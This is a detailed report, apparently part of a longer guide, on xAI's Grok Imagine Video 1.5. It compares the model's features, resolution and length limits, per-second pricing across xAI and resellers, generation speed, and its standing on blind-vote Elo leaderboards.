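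Vercel's page gives a limit of seven reference images and warns that Grok ignores a pinned last frame. xAI's documentation now contradicts both statements. But Vercel runs the gateway that handles its customers' requests, so the warning is correct for them if Vercel's software still removes the last frame before forwarding a request. xAI notes that developers need a recent version of Vercel's software kit to use the new options. The safest approach for anyone using a reseller is to check xAI's documentation for what the model can do, then send a test request to see whether the reseller passes a given option along.

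In the table, "June" means general availability in mid-June 2026 and "now" means xAI's documentation as of 13 November. The June entries for Video 1.5 follow xAI's account, not Cloudflare's. The entry for reference-to-video is based on Tech Dev Notes, which recorded that in its August revision xAI removed a statement that Video 1.5 didn't support it.

| Operation | Earlier model, June | Earlier model, now | Video 1.5, June | Video 1.5, now |
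|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate from a starting image | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generate from text alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, through a hidden first frame |
| Generate from reference images | Yes | Yes, up to 7 | No | Yes, up to 14 |
| Use preset voices | No | No | No | Yes, up to 3 |
| Pin the last frame | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pin keyframes inside the clip | No | No | No | Yes, up to 4 |
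| Edit an existing clip | Yes | Yes | No (Cloudflare lists it for the preview) | No |
| Extend an existing clip | Yes | Yes | No (Cloudflare lists it for the preview) | No |

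## Interface documents: aspect ratio, resolution and clip length

Developers using the Video 1.5 preview through Cloudflare could request 1 to 15 seconds of video at 480p or 720p. Cloudflare's page lists seven aspect ratios (1:1, 16:9, 9:16, 4:3, 3:4, 3:2 and 2:3). xAI has since added 1080p and two wider aspect ratios but kept the 15-second maximum.

### The limits side by side

When xAI announced general availability, it wrote that developers could "choose your resolution and duration" but didn't list the options, so the middle column of the table relies on companies that offered the model. *Grok 1.5*, a help page from the stock footage company Artlist, and *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Is Now Available*, a notice from the advertising platform AdGreetz, both list clip lengths of 1 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p. The aspect ratios in that column come from Runware's list for the preview. The last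 column follows xAI's video guide as of 13 November.

| | Preview, per Cloudflare | General availability, per resellers | Now, per xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 to 15 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds | 1 to 15 seconds |
| Aspect ratios | 1:1, 16:9, 9:16, 4:3, 3:4, 3:2, 2:3 | The same seven | The same seven, plus 21:9 and 5:2 |
| Resolution | 480p, 720p | 480p, 720p | 480p, 720p, 1080p (reference-to-video stops at 720p) |
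| Default length | Not listed | Varies | 8 seconds |
| Default resolution | Not listed | Varies | 480p |

Separate lists of ratios and resolutions don't show which combinations work. Runware's table for the preview has pixel sizes for all seven ratios at 480p but only five at 720p, with 3:2 and 2:3 missing. Its table for the generally available model includes 720p sizes for those two ratios. Runware may simply have left two rows out of the first table.

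The resolution label sets the shorter side of the frame. A vertical 720p clip is 720 pixels wide and 1,280 high, and a square one is 720 by 720. The square clip has 56% as many pixels as a widescreen clip with the same label.

### Defaults

If a request doesn't specify a length or resolution, xAI returns eight seconds of video at 480p. Cloudflare's Milky Way example leaves out the resolution, so a developer who copies it will probably get a 480p clip.

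Resellers choose their own defaults. Runware's are six seconds and 480p. Scenario's *xAI*, a parameter list from November, gives five seconds and 720p for Video 1.5, and CometAPI's *Create an xAI video* gives eight seconds and 720p. Someone who tests two resellers with the same picture and prompt, but doesn't set the resolution, could conclude that one sells a sharper model when only the default resolution differs.

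AdGreetz recommends clips of five to eight seconds "for the most stable results", about half the 15-second maximum. This is one customer's advice, given without measurements, but it is a reason to test a 15-second shot before planning a project around that length.

### When the ratio setting has no effect

In image-to-video, the clip has the same aspect ratio as the starting image, and xAI ignores the ratio setting. A developer who supplies a landscape photograph and requests 9:16 for a phone screen gets a landscape clip.

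Cloudflare lists seven aspect ratios for the preview, which could only animate still images. If xAI applied the same rule in June, the ratio setting had no effect. Runware's page for the preview partly supports this, because it says that a clip requested by resolution automatically matches the input's aspect ratio.

Some resellers' pages imply otherwise. CometAPI offers a ratio setting for image-to-video and lists the frame size that each combination of ratio and resolution should produce, such as 720 by 1,280 pixels for 9:16 at 720p. Atlas Cloud's *Grok Imagine Video v1.5 Image-to-Video* also lists an output ratio setting. These companies might crop or reshape the image before forwarding it, or they might pass along a setting that xAI ignores. Developers can avoid relying on the setting by cropping the image to the right shape before sending it.

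The aspect ratio setting does work in text-to-video, which has no supplied image to follow and defaults to 16:9. The two new ratios are also most useful there. xAI suggests 21:9 for cinematic widescreen and 5:2 for web banners. Tech Dev Notes recorded both ratios in xAI's documentation for still images on 21 August. Since text-to-video begins with a still that xAI generates, the video versions probably arrived on or after that date. They were in the video guide by 13 November, though Scenario still listed only the original seven ratios on 5 November.

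Editing runs on the earlier model, and developers can't set the aspect ratio, length or resolution. The edited clip copies all three from its source, up to 8.7 seconds and 720p. xAI doesn't explain the 8.7-second limit, which was already in its documentation in May.

These caps affect anyone who wants to edit a clip generated with Video 1.5. A 15-second clip at 1080p is too long to edit in one piece, and the edited part comes back at 720p. Scenario automatically prepares uploads to fit the limits, so a customer who submits all 15 seconds may get a result without the last 6.3 seconds.

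### The second list of sizes on Cloudflare's page

Cloudflare's page for the preview separately lists four frame sizes: 848x480, 1696x960, 1280x720 and 1920x1080. Two of these are larger than 720p, the highest option in the page's resolution list. Cloudflare's page for the earlier model lists the same four values under "size".

The list seems to have come from xAI. It also appears in CometAPI's older copy of the technical specification for xAI's video API, whose examples use only the earlier model. The specification marks the size setting as deprecated, which means it still exists but developers should no longer use it. They should set the ratio and resolution instead. On its newer page, CometAPI tells customers not to send a size at all.

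xAI may have offered, or planned to offer, an enlarged version of each standard size. In the list of four sizes, 848x480 is followed by 1696x960, which is twice its width and height, and 1280x720 is followed by 1920x1080, which is one and a half times its width and height. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and xAI's documentation doesn't explain the list.

No source shows either of the larger sizes working on the preview. Runware lists sizes for the preview only up to 1280x720, and all four of its worked examples use that size. The documentation for progrok, an independent developer's tool for calling xAI's models, lists 480p and 720p as confirmed, with advice to treat 1080p as "conflicting" until a live test settles it.

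ModelsLab's listing for the preview advertised output "up to 1080p", but the listing is poor evidence for that resolution because a test contradicted its other unusual claim, that the preview accepted text input. When progrok's developer sent the preview a prompt without an image, xAI's server returned an error.

No source shows the larger sizes failing, either. A developer could have checked in June by requesting 1920x1080 and measuring the returned file. Measuring it would have been necessary because a server can accept an obsolete setting and ignore it. The same test today would reveal little about the preview, because its old name probably leads to the current model, which produces 1080p.

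### From 720p to 1080p

The 720p limit that xAI gave for the preview still applied at general availability and drew criticism. WinBuzzer's *xAI Releases Grok Imagine Video 1.5 for AI Video Creators* called resolution "the main limit" and noted that several rival tools already offered 1080p. WinBuzzer thought 720p might be enough for social media clips and early drafts but would put off people making video for demanding clients.

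xAI began to lift the limit on 24 June, for clips that start from an image. On 31 July, xAI announced "native 1080p" for both image-to-video and text-to-video, in the API and in the Grok apps.

The July announcement leaves it unclear whether the 1080p video developers had been getting since June was native. xAI may have upscaled 720p clips at first and switched to native rendering in July. Or the June output may already have been native, in which case the July news was the addition of text-to-video and the apps. It is therefore safe to date native 1080p only from 31 July.

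Tech Dev Notes reported in August that reference-to-video didn't get the increase to 1080p. A furniture shop that wants 1080p clips of the same armchair therefore has to prepare a starting image for each scene instead of using reference images.

### Native rendering and upscaling

A widescreen 720p frame has 1,280 × 720 = 921,600 pixels. A 1080p frame has 1,920 × 1,080 = 2,073,600, or 2.25 times as many.

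In native rendering, the model generates video directly at 1080p. In upscaling, it generates a 720p clip, and a second process enlarges each frame and estimates the added pixels. The enlarged frame has nine pixels for every four in the original.

If a distant shop sign in a clip is an unreadable smudge at 720p, an upscaler can sharpen the edges of the letters, but it has no record of the intended text. A model that renders natively at a higher resolution has more pixels for each letter, though it may still get the spelling wrong. xAI's July announcement doesn't compare native and upscaled clips.

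xAI's *Image & Video Overview* lists the same three resolutions for Video 1.5 and the cheaper Video 1.5 Lite, but only Video 1.5 renders 1080p natively. Lite enlarges 720p output to 1080p. The resulting files have the same dimensions, so a video's dimensions don't show whether it was rendered natively or enlarged.

Separate tools can also upscale video. Adobe's *Upscale videos*, a help page for the company's own tool, describes output at 1080p or 4K. The user chooses between a "precise" setting that makes minor improvements and a "creative" one that changes the style, and between subtle and bold detail. Adobe recommends starting with precise and subtle for natural results. With a tool like this, Video 1.5 users could deliver 1080p files in early June, and they can still use one for reference-to-video.

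Higher-resolution video takes longer to generate. A 1920x1080 frame has about five times as many pixels as an 848x480 frame. It makes sense to test prompts at 480p and save 1080p for the versions worth keeping, although a new run at 1080p may not reproduce the draft's exact movement.

### Chaining clips past 15 seconds

A single request for a new clip returns at most 15 seconds of video, so a one-minute scene needs at least four clips. Artlist notes that users can ask for several shots within one clip, which helps with a short sequence but doesn't raise the limit.

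xAI's suggested method, animating a separate still for each shot, suits scenes with cuts. Viewers expect the picture to change at a cut, so a small difference in movement won't bother them, but they will notice if the actor's face or jacket has changed. Basenor names the character, the lighting and the surrounding world as the things that are hard to keep the same from shot to shot. It also quotes a claim from Grok that Video 1.5 connects shots with "greater continuity", but leaves it to users to test. Much of the consistency has to come from the stills, because the model works on each shot without seeing the others.

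A continuous take is harder. Each clip can start from the previous clip's last frame at up to 1080p, but if a woman has turned her back to the camera by the end of one clip, the model has to invent her face when she turns around in the next. Faults can also build up, because if a hand is slightly distorted in the last frame, the next 15 seconds start with that distortion. Starting each shot from a separate, clean still avoids this buildup.

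Extension saves the developer from joining the files, but its limits are tighter. According to xAI, the source must last 2 to 15 seconds, and each extension adds 2 to 10 seconds, six by default. A 15-second clip can therefore grow to 25 seconds. That file is too long to extend again, so the developer has to extract its final 15 seconds, extend those and join the new footage to the rest. Reaching a minute this way takes five extensions after the first clip.

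Extended footage can drift for the same reason as clips chained by their last frames. *Grok Imagine Video Extension*, from the model host Replicate, explains that the model reads the last frame of the source and continues from there. Extending a Video 1.5 clip also requires switching to the earlier model, so the quality may drop at the join. The output is limited to 720p, even if the first clip was 1080p.

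Reference images and preset voices are xAI's main remedy for drift. In its July announcement, xAI promised "the same face and the same voice in every scene". The developer supplies the same references with every request, so a later clip doesn't depend on what was visible at the end of the previous one. A developer who needs a 1080p film has to upscale the clips.

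## Price lists: what a clip costs

xAI charges for Video 1.5 by the second of finished video. xAI's *Pricing*, last updated on 10 October 2026, gives rates of $0.08 at 480p, $0.14 at 720p and $0.25 at 1080p, plus $0.01 for each input image. A ten-second 720p clip made from one picture therefore costs $1.41. A finished scene usually costs several times what its length suggests, because the developer also pays for the attempts that nobody uses.

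### xAI's rates

The 480p and 720p rates haven't changed since the preview. The Context reported them from xAI's model page on 10 June, and Tech Dev Notes recorded no price change when xAI dropped the preview label a week later. xAI added the 1080p rate afterwards, when it introduced that resolution.

| | Per input image | 480p, per second | 720p, per second | 1080p, per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
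| Video 1.5 | $0.01 | $0.08 | $0.14 | $0.25 |
| Earlier model | $0.002 | $0.05 | $0.07 | Not offered |
| Video 1.5 Lite | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.03 | $0.14 |

For Video 1.5, the calculation is:

cost = (seconds of video × rate) + ($0.01 × number of input images)

With one input image and default settings, an eight-second clip at 480p costs $0.65. The most expensive clip from a single image, 15 seconds at 1080p, costs $3.76. Input images add little to the total. Even with the maximum of 14 reference images, a ten-second clip at 720p costs $1.54.

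The price of a clip includes sound, and xAI lists no discount for a silent clip. Preset voices are also free, according to xAI's model page. xAI lists no charge for the hidden still that it generates at the start of a text-to-video request. Developers can check this with one request, because every API response has included the request's exact cost since April, according to xAI's release notes.

Higher resolutions are cheaper per pixel. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, but a second of 1080p video costs only about 1.8 times as much.

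xAI bills video at its standard rates even when a customer submits requests in batches. It takes 20% off some of its text models for batched requests, which can take up to a day or so to return results. Batches can still help a company with a large backlog of video requests, because they don't count toward the request limit.

Developers who store finished clips with xAI pay an extra $0.025 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) per day, plus $0.20 per gibibyte to download them. Storing 100 gibibytes for 30 days would cost $75.

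### How rejected attempts add up

A one-minute sequence might consist of six ten-second shots. If the first attempt at every shot is good enough, the sequence costs $8.46 at 720p. If each shot takes three attempts, the developer pays $25.38 for 18 clips. Two-thirds of that, $16.92, is for unused clips.

Three attempts per shot is an assumption. A slow camera push toward a helmet may work the first time, while two people dancing may take ten tries. Each extra round of attempts at all six shots adds $8.46. At 1080p, the same 18 clips cost $45.18.

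It is cheapest to reject a shot before the video stage. xAI's current image model, grok-imagine-image-2.0, costs $0.04 to $0.08 per picture, depending on size and quality. Ten candidate stills at the lowest rate cost $0.40, less than a third of the price of one video attempt. But a good still doesn't prevent motion errors in the video, such as a person walking strangely.

Low-resolution drafts help with movement. A ten-second draft at 480p costs $0.81, so making two drafts and one 720p final for each shot would reduce the cost of the sequence to $18.18, provided each final is usable.

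Editing is another option when a clip has only one fault. xAI's video edits run on the earlier model, where the developer pays $0.01 per second of source video plus the normal output rate. An eight-second edit at 720p costs $0.64, compared with $1.13 for a new attempt on Video 1.5. xAI's page for the earlier model says the price of extending clips is promotional and may change, so a developer planning a long scene around extensions should check the current price first.

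At the current limit of ten requests a second, a faulty program that kept requesting ten-second 720p clips would cost $14.10 every second. The main protection is that most customers prepay, and by default xAI rejects requests once the credit runs out, according to its billing guide. Customers who turn on automatic top-ups can set a monthly maximum. The smallest automatic top-up is $25, slightly less than the price of the 18-clip sequence. xAI refunds unused credit only where the law requires it.

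### Failed and blocked requests

xAI charges for a video that breaks its usage rules if its system has already generated it. Its price list states this for API requests in general: when a request violates the guidelines, "we will still charge for the generation". A ten-second 720p clip that xAI blocks at this stage would cost $1.41 and leave the developer with nothing to use.

xAI's video guide suggests that its checks can happen at either stage. Its error codes cover requests that moderation blocks, and its sample reply for a finished clip has a field for whether the clip passed. For violations caught before generation, xAI lists a $0.05 fee, but only in its Responses API, a separate interface used mainly for conversations with Grok. It lists no such fee for video requests.

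xAI's price list doesn't cover ordinary technical failures, such as a job that stops because the servers are overloaded. The Context had already noted in June that xAI's model page left the charge for failed attempts unclear. EmpirioLabs' *Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, a reseller's page, is more specific. EmpirioLabs doesn't bill for failed requests, but it does bill for videos blocked after generation, which it attributes to xAI's policy.

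That is good evidence for the charge on blocked videos, since it agrees with xAI's own rule, but weaker evidence on technical failures, because a reseller could cover that cost itself. A developer who buys directly from xAI can check the account's usage record after a failed job to see whether xAI charged for it.

The charge for blocked videos matters most to companies whose customers write their own prompts. If a greeting-card app sends every prompt straight to xAI, its owner pays when a user asks for something forbidden and xAI catches it only in the finished clip. Screening prompts first with a cheap text model could save money.

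### The $4.20 error

Some June coverage gave the price of Video 1.5 at 720p as $4.20 a minute, half the real figure. StreamingMeme's *xAI launches Grok Video 1.5 at 86% lower price than Sora* (2026), which credits the news site TechTimes, gives $4.20 a minute in its summary but the correct $0.14 a second further down, which is $8.40 a minute.

The wrong figure probably came from the earlier model, which costs $0.07 a second at 720p, or $4.20 a minute. DeepLearning.AI had used the $4.20 figure correctly in its article on that model, *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. Someone may have carried it over without noticing that xAI had doubled the rate.

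The error also affects the headline comparison with OpenAI's Sora. For $4.20 to be 86% cheaper, Sora would have to cost $30 a minute, or $0.50 a second. Against that price, the correct discount is 72%. But RCTV's *AI Video Weekly Roundup* (2026) lists Sora 2 Pro, OpenAI's more expensive version, at $0.30 a second for 720p, or $18 a minute. At the same resolution, Video 1.5 was about 53% cheaper. The comparison was of limited use to buyers because OpenAI had announced in March that it was discontinuing Sora.

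RCTV made a different mistake about Video 1.5, reporting a single rate of $0.08 a second, or $4.80 a minute, for all resolutions. That is the 480p rate, and a 720p budget based on it would be 43% too low. The mistake may come from the layout of xAI's model page, where $0.08 appears on its own near the top and the rates for each resolution come further down.

A listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software, gives the image-to-video prices as $0.08 and $0.14 "per video". If that were right, a 15-second clip at 720p would cost $0.14 instead of $2.10. The numbers match xAI's per-second rates, so the label is almost certainly wrong, and a buyer should check the first bill before ordering thousands of clips.

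### What customers pay through Cloudflare and other resellers

Cloudflare doesn't publish a price for the Video 1.5 preview. Its listing directs customers to their account dashboard, which requires a login.

Cloudflare's billing rules allow a reasonable estimate of what a clip costs. Cloudflare takes its fee when the customer buys credits, not on each request, so a ten-second 720p clip should reduce the customer's balance by $1.41. The full cost also includes a share of that fee. Cloudflare's 12-second Milky Way example probably comes back at 480p, which would be $0.97 at xAI's rates.

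Other resellers publish their prices, which range from xAI's own rates to about 20% above them. Vercel sells the model at xAI's rates with no platform fee, as Chitgopekar and colleagues announced on 3 June. Krea's *Grok Imagine 1.5*, a price page from a company that makes AI design tools, lists prices 5% above xAI's at all three resolutions. Pika, a video generation company that also resells other companies' models, has the same 5% markup on the two resolutions in its developer catalogue. EmpirioLabs and ModelsLab charge 20% more than xAI.

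The table uses the same shot as before, a ten-second 720p clip from one image, and the same 18 attempts.

| Seller | Per second | Per input image | One clip | 18 clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | $0.14 | $0.01 | $1.41 | $25.38 |
| Vercel | $0.14 | $0.01 | $1.41 | $25.38 |
| Pika | $0.147 | $0.0105 | $1.48 | $26.65 |
| EmpirioLabs | $0.168 | $0.05 | $1.73 | $31.14 |

EmpirioLabs charges five times xAI's fee for an input image, which raises its total markup on this job to about 23%. Seven reference images, the most EmpirioLabs accepts, cost $0.35 there, compared with $0.07 from xAI.

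A markup can still be worth paying to have a single account and bill. Some customers have had no choice. According to its billing FAQ, xAI couldn't process Indian payment cards for its API and suggested that those customers consider another company's API in the meantime.

### Video 1.5 Lite

Video 1.5 Lite is xAI's cheapest video model. A ten-second 720p clip made from one image costs $0.31, 78% less than on Video 1.5. The 18 attempts that cost $25.38 on Video 1.5 would cost $5.58 on Lite.

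xAI probably released it around the start of October 2026. Lite doesn't appear in xAI's release notes up to September, but it was in the price list by 10 October. The 1 October release in Vercel's table of xAI models may well be Lite. xAI's release notes omit some other additions, so an earlier date is possible. xAI still marked the model as "New" in its overview of 13 November.

Lite accepts text or a starting image, makes clips of up to 15 seconds and produces lip-synced speech. It lacks most of the controls that xAI added to Video 1.5 after June, including reference images, preset voices, pinned last frames and keyframes. xAI recommends it for "simple videos". Lite is adequate for a shop that wants a few seconds of steam rising from a coffee cup, but a series with a recurring presenter needs the full model.

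Lite's 1080p option is much less of a bargain. It costs $0.14 a second, nearly five times Lite's 720p rate, although xAI produces it by upscaling 720p video, so the developer effectively pays $0.11 a second for the upscaling. Ten seconds of upscaled 1080p from Lite costs $1.41, the same as ten seconds of 720p from Video 1.5. Ten seconds of native 1080p from Video 1.5 costs $2.51. Anyone who already has upscaling software could buy a ten-second 720p clip from Lite for $0.31 and upscale it themselves.

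Lite also costs less than half as much as the earlier model at both 480p and 720p, so the earlier model remains useful mainly for editing, extension and cheap reference-to-video clips.

Some developers may want to use Lite for drafts. Making two 480p drafts on Lite and one 720p final on Video 1.5 for each of the six shots would cost $10.98, well under half the price of making every attempt on Video 1.5. But the two models may respond differently to the same prompt, so while a Lite draft can show that an idea is wrong, it is poor evidence that the final will work.

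### Rival prices

Video 1.5 looked inexpensive in June partly because the press compared it with the most expensive alternatives. StreamingMeme compared it with a version of Google's Veo that cost $24 a minute, almost three times the correct price of Video 1.5. Google was already selling a much cheaper version, Veo 3.1 Lite. In *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, Google said that Lite cost less than half as much as Veo 3.1 Fast, another of its cheaper models.

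By November, Google was selling 720p video for half what xAI charges for Video 1.5. gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026) reports that Google's model costs $0.07 a second at general availability, 30% less than its predecessor. If that price includes sound, as xAI's does, ten seconds cost $0.70 with Google's model, $1.40 with Video 1.5 before the image fee, and $0.30 with Lite. Google's model also matches Video 1.5's 15-second limit. A minute of video from Google's model costs $4.20, the price reporters wrongly gave for xAI's model in June.

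Prices in China have fallen further. Shengshu launched its Vidu Q4 preview on 8 October at prices from 0.09 yuan (a little over one US cent) a second, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026). A "from" price normally applies to the cheapest settings, so the closest comparison is probably Lite's $0.02 at 480p, not the 720p rate of Video 1.5. Another Chinese competitor, Kuaishou, had started testing Kling 4.0 and a lighter Flash version but hadn't published an API price for Flash by mid-October.

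| Model | 720p, per second | 720p, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro, June 2026 | $0.30 | $18.00 |
| Video 1.5 | $0.14 | $8.40 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, November 2026 | $0.07 | $4.20 |
| Video 1.5 Lite | $0.03 | $1.80 |

xAI has kept Video 1.5 at its June price while competitors have cut theirs, and has used Lite to compete at the bottom of the market. For a buyer, the price per second matters less than the price per usable clip. If Video 1.5 needs two attempts at a shot and a model at half the price needs four, the bill is the same.

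### App subscriptions

A Grok subscription doesn't cover API use, which xAI bills separately, though the same login works for both. In June, according to *Grok Imagine 1.5* in the newsletter Roo, free users got five credits a day, SuperGrok Lite cost $10 a month for clips of up to six seconds at 480p, and SuperGrok cost $30 a month for clips of up to 15 seconds at 720p, with a daily allowance. Through the API, $30 would buy 21 ten-second 720p clips, so the subscription is probably cheaper for someone who makes a few clips by hand every day. But it can't replace the API, because app users got Video 1.5 Fast at launch, and a company can't build its own product on a personal subscription's daily allowance.

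## Timings, blind votes and outside tests: how fast and how good

According to xAI, Video 1.5 Fast takes about 25 seconds to make a six-second 720p clip in the Grok apps. Developers get the standard model, which takes about 34 seconds for a typical request on one reseller's service, probably for a slightly shorter clip. In blind votes, Video 1.5 came first or second on several public rankings in June 2026. By December it was 11th of 51 models on Arena, a site where the public compares AI models, and most of the models above it were newer.

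### The 25-second claim

When it announced general availability, xAI wrote that Fast "almost doubles generation speed", taking about 25 seconds compared with "40+ seconds in our previous model". By those figures, Fast is at least 1.6 times as fast. It would be twice as fast if the previous model took 50 seconds.

xAI doesn't disclose how many clips it timed, how busy its servers were, or whether the 25 seconds includes waiting in a queue and downloading the file. A user who submits a prompt at a busy time may wait much longer than someone testing an idle server.

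xAI also doesn't explain how Fast differs from the standard model. It may run the same model on more or better hardware, which would leave the picture unchanged. Or it may use a smaller model trained to imitate the larger one, a technique called distillation, which can cost some quality. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis treats distillation as a sign that a supplier has altered a model, and it labels such versions "Modified" in its listings.

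It is unclear which model took more than 40 seconds. RCTV read "previous model" as the Video 1.5 preview, not the January model. A figure from 8 June gives that reading some support. Blockchain.News' *Grok Imagine Video tops Design Arena* (2026), citing Grok's account on X, reports that the preview took an average of 41.2 seconds per clip on Design Arena, another voting site, but doesn't give the length of the clips. If RCTV is right, Fast is about 1.6 times as fast as the standard Video 1.5. If xAI meant the January model, its announcement doesn't show how much time Fast saves over the standard version.

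Fast had not reached the API under that name by 13 November. xAI's video guide of that date lists only the earlier model, Video 1.5 and Video 1.5 Lite, and xAI doesn't say whether Lite is related to Fast. A company therefore can't rely on xAI's figure to promise its customers a clip in 25 seconds.

### Timings for the API model

The best independent timing comes from the reseller OpenRouter, whose page for Video 1.5, *SpaceXAI*, gives a median of 33.89 seconds from submitting a request to receiving the finished video.

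OpenRouter also reports a speed of 9.4 seconds of video per minute of waiting. At that speed, a wait of 33.89 seconds produces about 5.3 seconds of video, so the typical request is probably for a clip of five or six seconds. This is a rough estimate because the two medians may not describe the same requests.

Expressing xAI's figures in the same unit makes them easier to compare.

| Model | Source | Seconds of video per minute of waiting |
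|---|---|---|
| Video 1.5 Fast, in the apps | xAI | 14.4 |
| "Previous model" | xAI | 9.0 at most |
| Video 1.5, through the API | OpenRouter | 9.4 |

On these numbers, Fast is about 1.5 times as fast as the standard model that developers buy. The comparison is imperfect because xAI timed 720p clips, while OpenRouter's customers can choose any resolution. If many of them use the 480p default, the standard model would be slower at 720p than the 9.4 figure.

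At OpenRouter's speed, a 10-second clip would take a little over a minute and a 15-second clip about a minute and a half, if the wait grows in proportion to the clip's length. According to xAI's guide, longer clips, higher resolutions and more complex scenes all increase the wait.

Over the three days covered by OpenRouter's page, the model was always reachable and returned a result 99.14% of the time, with errors and empty replies counted as failures. A developer making a thousand clips a day can expect to retry a few.

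Artificial Analysis documents its timing method more fully in its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. The clock starts when its program submits a request and stops when the program has downloaded the clip, so the time includes any wait in the queue. For text-to-video, the program repeats the test every two hours, and the published figure is the median of the last three days, or about 36 measurements. The program checks each job every tenth of a second, so polling delay adds almost nothing to the result.

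Even these timings should be compared carefully because their settings differ. The methodology specifies ten seconds of video at 1080p, Artificial Analysis' *Video Model Comparisons* uses a five-second clip at 720p, and xAI uses six seconds at 720p.

### How blind votes become a score

In a blind vote, a person watches two clips that different models made from the same image and prompt, then picks the better one without knowing which model made which. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a clip because they like the company. Artificial Analysis also shows the clips in random positions and accepts a vote only after each has played for at least eight seconds.

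A ranking site turns thousands of these votes into Elo ratings, a system devised for chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-rated model:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Some coverage in June reported that Video 1.5 scored 52 points higher than the earlier model. Under the Elo formula, that gap means voters would prefer Video 1.5 in about 57% of direct comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−52/400)) ≈ 0.57) and the older, cheaper model in the other 43%.

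A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. A 200-point lead raises that to 76%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. Most leading video models are within 100 points of each other, so a model ranked several places below another still wins many of their matchups.

Only the gaps between scores on the same ranking have meaning, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave every prediction the same. So each site has to choose a reference point, and Artificial Analysis fixes one model at 1,000. A score of 1,330 on one ranking can therefore represent a weaker result than 1,113 on another.

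Every rating also has a margin of error, which shrinks as more votes come in. Artificial Analysis publishes a 95% interval with each score but warns that the intervals may be slightly too narrow. Its calculation treats every vote as independent, although several votes may come from the same person or concern the same prompt.

### Four scores from June

In June, Video 1.5 had at least four Elo scores on different rankings, from 1,113 to 1,473.

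| Score in June | Ranking | Position in June | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,473 | Arena, image-to-video | 1st | 1,453 on 1 December |
| 1,357 | Design Arena, image-to-video | 1st | None available |
| 1,330 | Probably Artificial Analysis, silent clips | 2nd | 1,328 in August |
| 1,113 | Artificial Analysis, clips with sound | 2nd | 1,111 in August; 1,067 in October, on a new scale |

The 1,330 score probably comes from Artificial Analysis' ranking for silent clips. CloudPrice, a site that compares AI model prices, lists the score with second place but doesn't name the ranking. An August copy of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* gives Video 1.5 a score of 1,328 for silent clips, and so close a match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

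June reports put Video 1.5 second with a score of 1,113, behind ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 at 1,194. Those figures almost certainly came from the ranking with sound, where the same page showed the two models at 1,111 and 1,191 in August. The 81-point gap in June means Video 1.5 would win only about 39% of comparisons with Seedance.

The score of 1,473 is the least well documented of the four. The tools directory aibestat attributes it to Arena and reports more than 5,500 votes, but xAI's announcements don't support some of the site's other claims about the model. If the vote count is right, the score was uncertain by roughly ten points in either direction. On Arena's ranking of 6 March 2026, a model with 4,111 votes had a margin of 11 points and one with 9,786 votes had a margin of 12. aibestat describes the lead over Seedance as narrow, so the lead may have been within the margin of error.

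Early scores on Arena can also shift because companies sometimes let Arena test a model anonymously before its release. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site then marks the score "preliminary" until the public version has collected enough new votes. The changelog has no entry for Video 1.5 joining the image-to-video ranking, so it doesn't show when the model's votes began.

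#### Who votes

Arena and Artificial Analysis ask different people to judge different clips. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, and since March 2026 only the person who wrote a prompt has been able to vote on the results. Arena removes votes where a clip reveals which model made it, and votes from users whose choices look statistically abnormal.

Artificial Analysis writes its prompts in advance and has people check each one. Its current image-to-video test with sound has 1,000 prompts, divided evenly among uses such as advertising, animation and real estate. The company screens the evaluators who vote and asks them to wear headphones.

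Arena's method better shows what ordinary users like when they get what they asked for. Artificial Analysis uses deliberately harder prompts, with large movements and several subjects interacting, so its ranking is more useful to a studio planning a complicated shot. Video 1.5 did well on both in June, so its early position is less likely to have come from one site's choice of prompts or voters.

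### Where Video 1.5 stands now

On 1 December 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Video 1.5 11th of 51 image-to-video models, with a score of 1,453. The earlier model was 15th at 1,410. The 43-point gap means voters would prefer Video 1.5 to its predecessor about 56% of the time, almost the same as the June figure. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led with 1,510, and Video 1.5 would win about 42% of comparisons with it. The page reports 2,699,223 votes across all the models, but no vote count or margin of error for each one.

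New competitors account for most of the fall from first place. Arena's changelog shows that five of the ten higher-ranked models arrived in August and September, including MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0. The top two, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash and Kling 4.0, arrived even later.

The other three had already come out by June. One is Seedance 2.0, which now leads Video 1.5 by 26 points, although aibestat listed it slightly behind. Video 1.5's score has dropped by 20 points, perhaps because its early votes were unusually favorable or because it does worse against newer opponents.

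The earlier model lost first place on Arena even though its score barely changed. It opened in first place with a score of 1,400, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. In March, xAI's best entry was still first, with 1,404 from 66,616 votes. By December, 14 models had passed the earlier model, though its score was slightly higher than at launch.

In August, Video 1.5 was fourth of 31 models on Artificial Analysis' ranking with sound, with a score of 1,111 ± 8 from 5,840 samples. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, a copy of the ranking from late October, puts it ninth of 23, with a score of 1,067 ± 17 from 3,463 samples.

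The scores of 1,111 in August and 1,067 in October can't be compared directly, because Artificial Analysis changed the model that it fixes at 1,000 between the two dates, from ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro to the 1080p version of Kling 3.0. Video 1.5's lead over that Kling model grew from 39 points to 67, so by this measure its standing with voters improved.

Higher resolution may have helped. Artificial Analysis's listed price for the model rose from $8.40 a minute in August to $15 in October, which matches the difference between xAI's 720p and 1080p rates, so the October voters were probably watching 1080p clips. Some of the change may also be noise, given the margin of 17 points. Artificial Analysis had restricted voting on this ranking to its screened evaluators.

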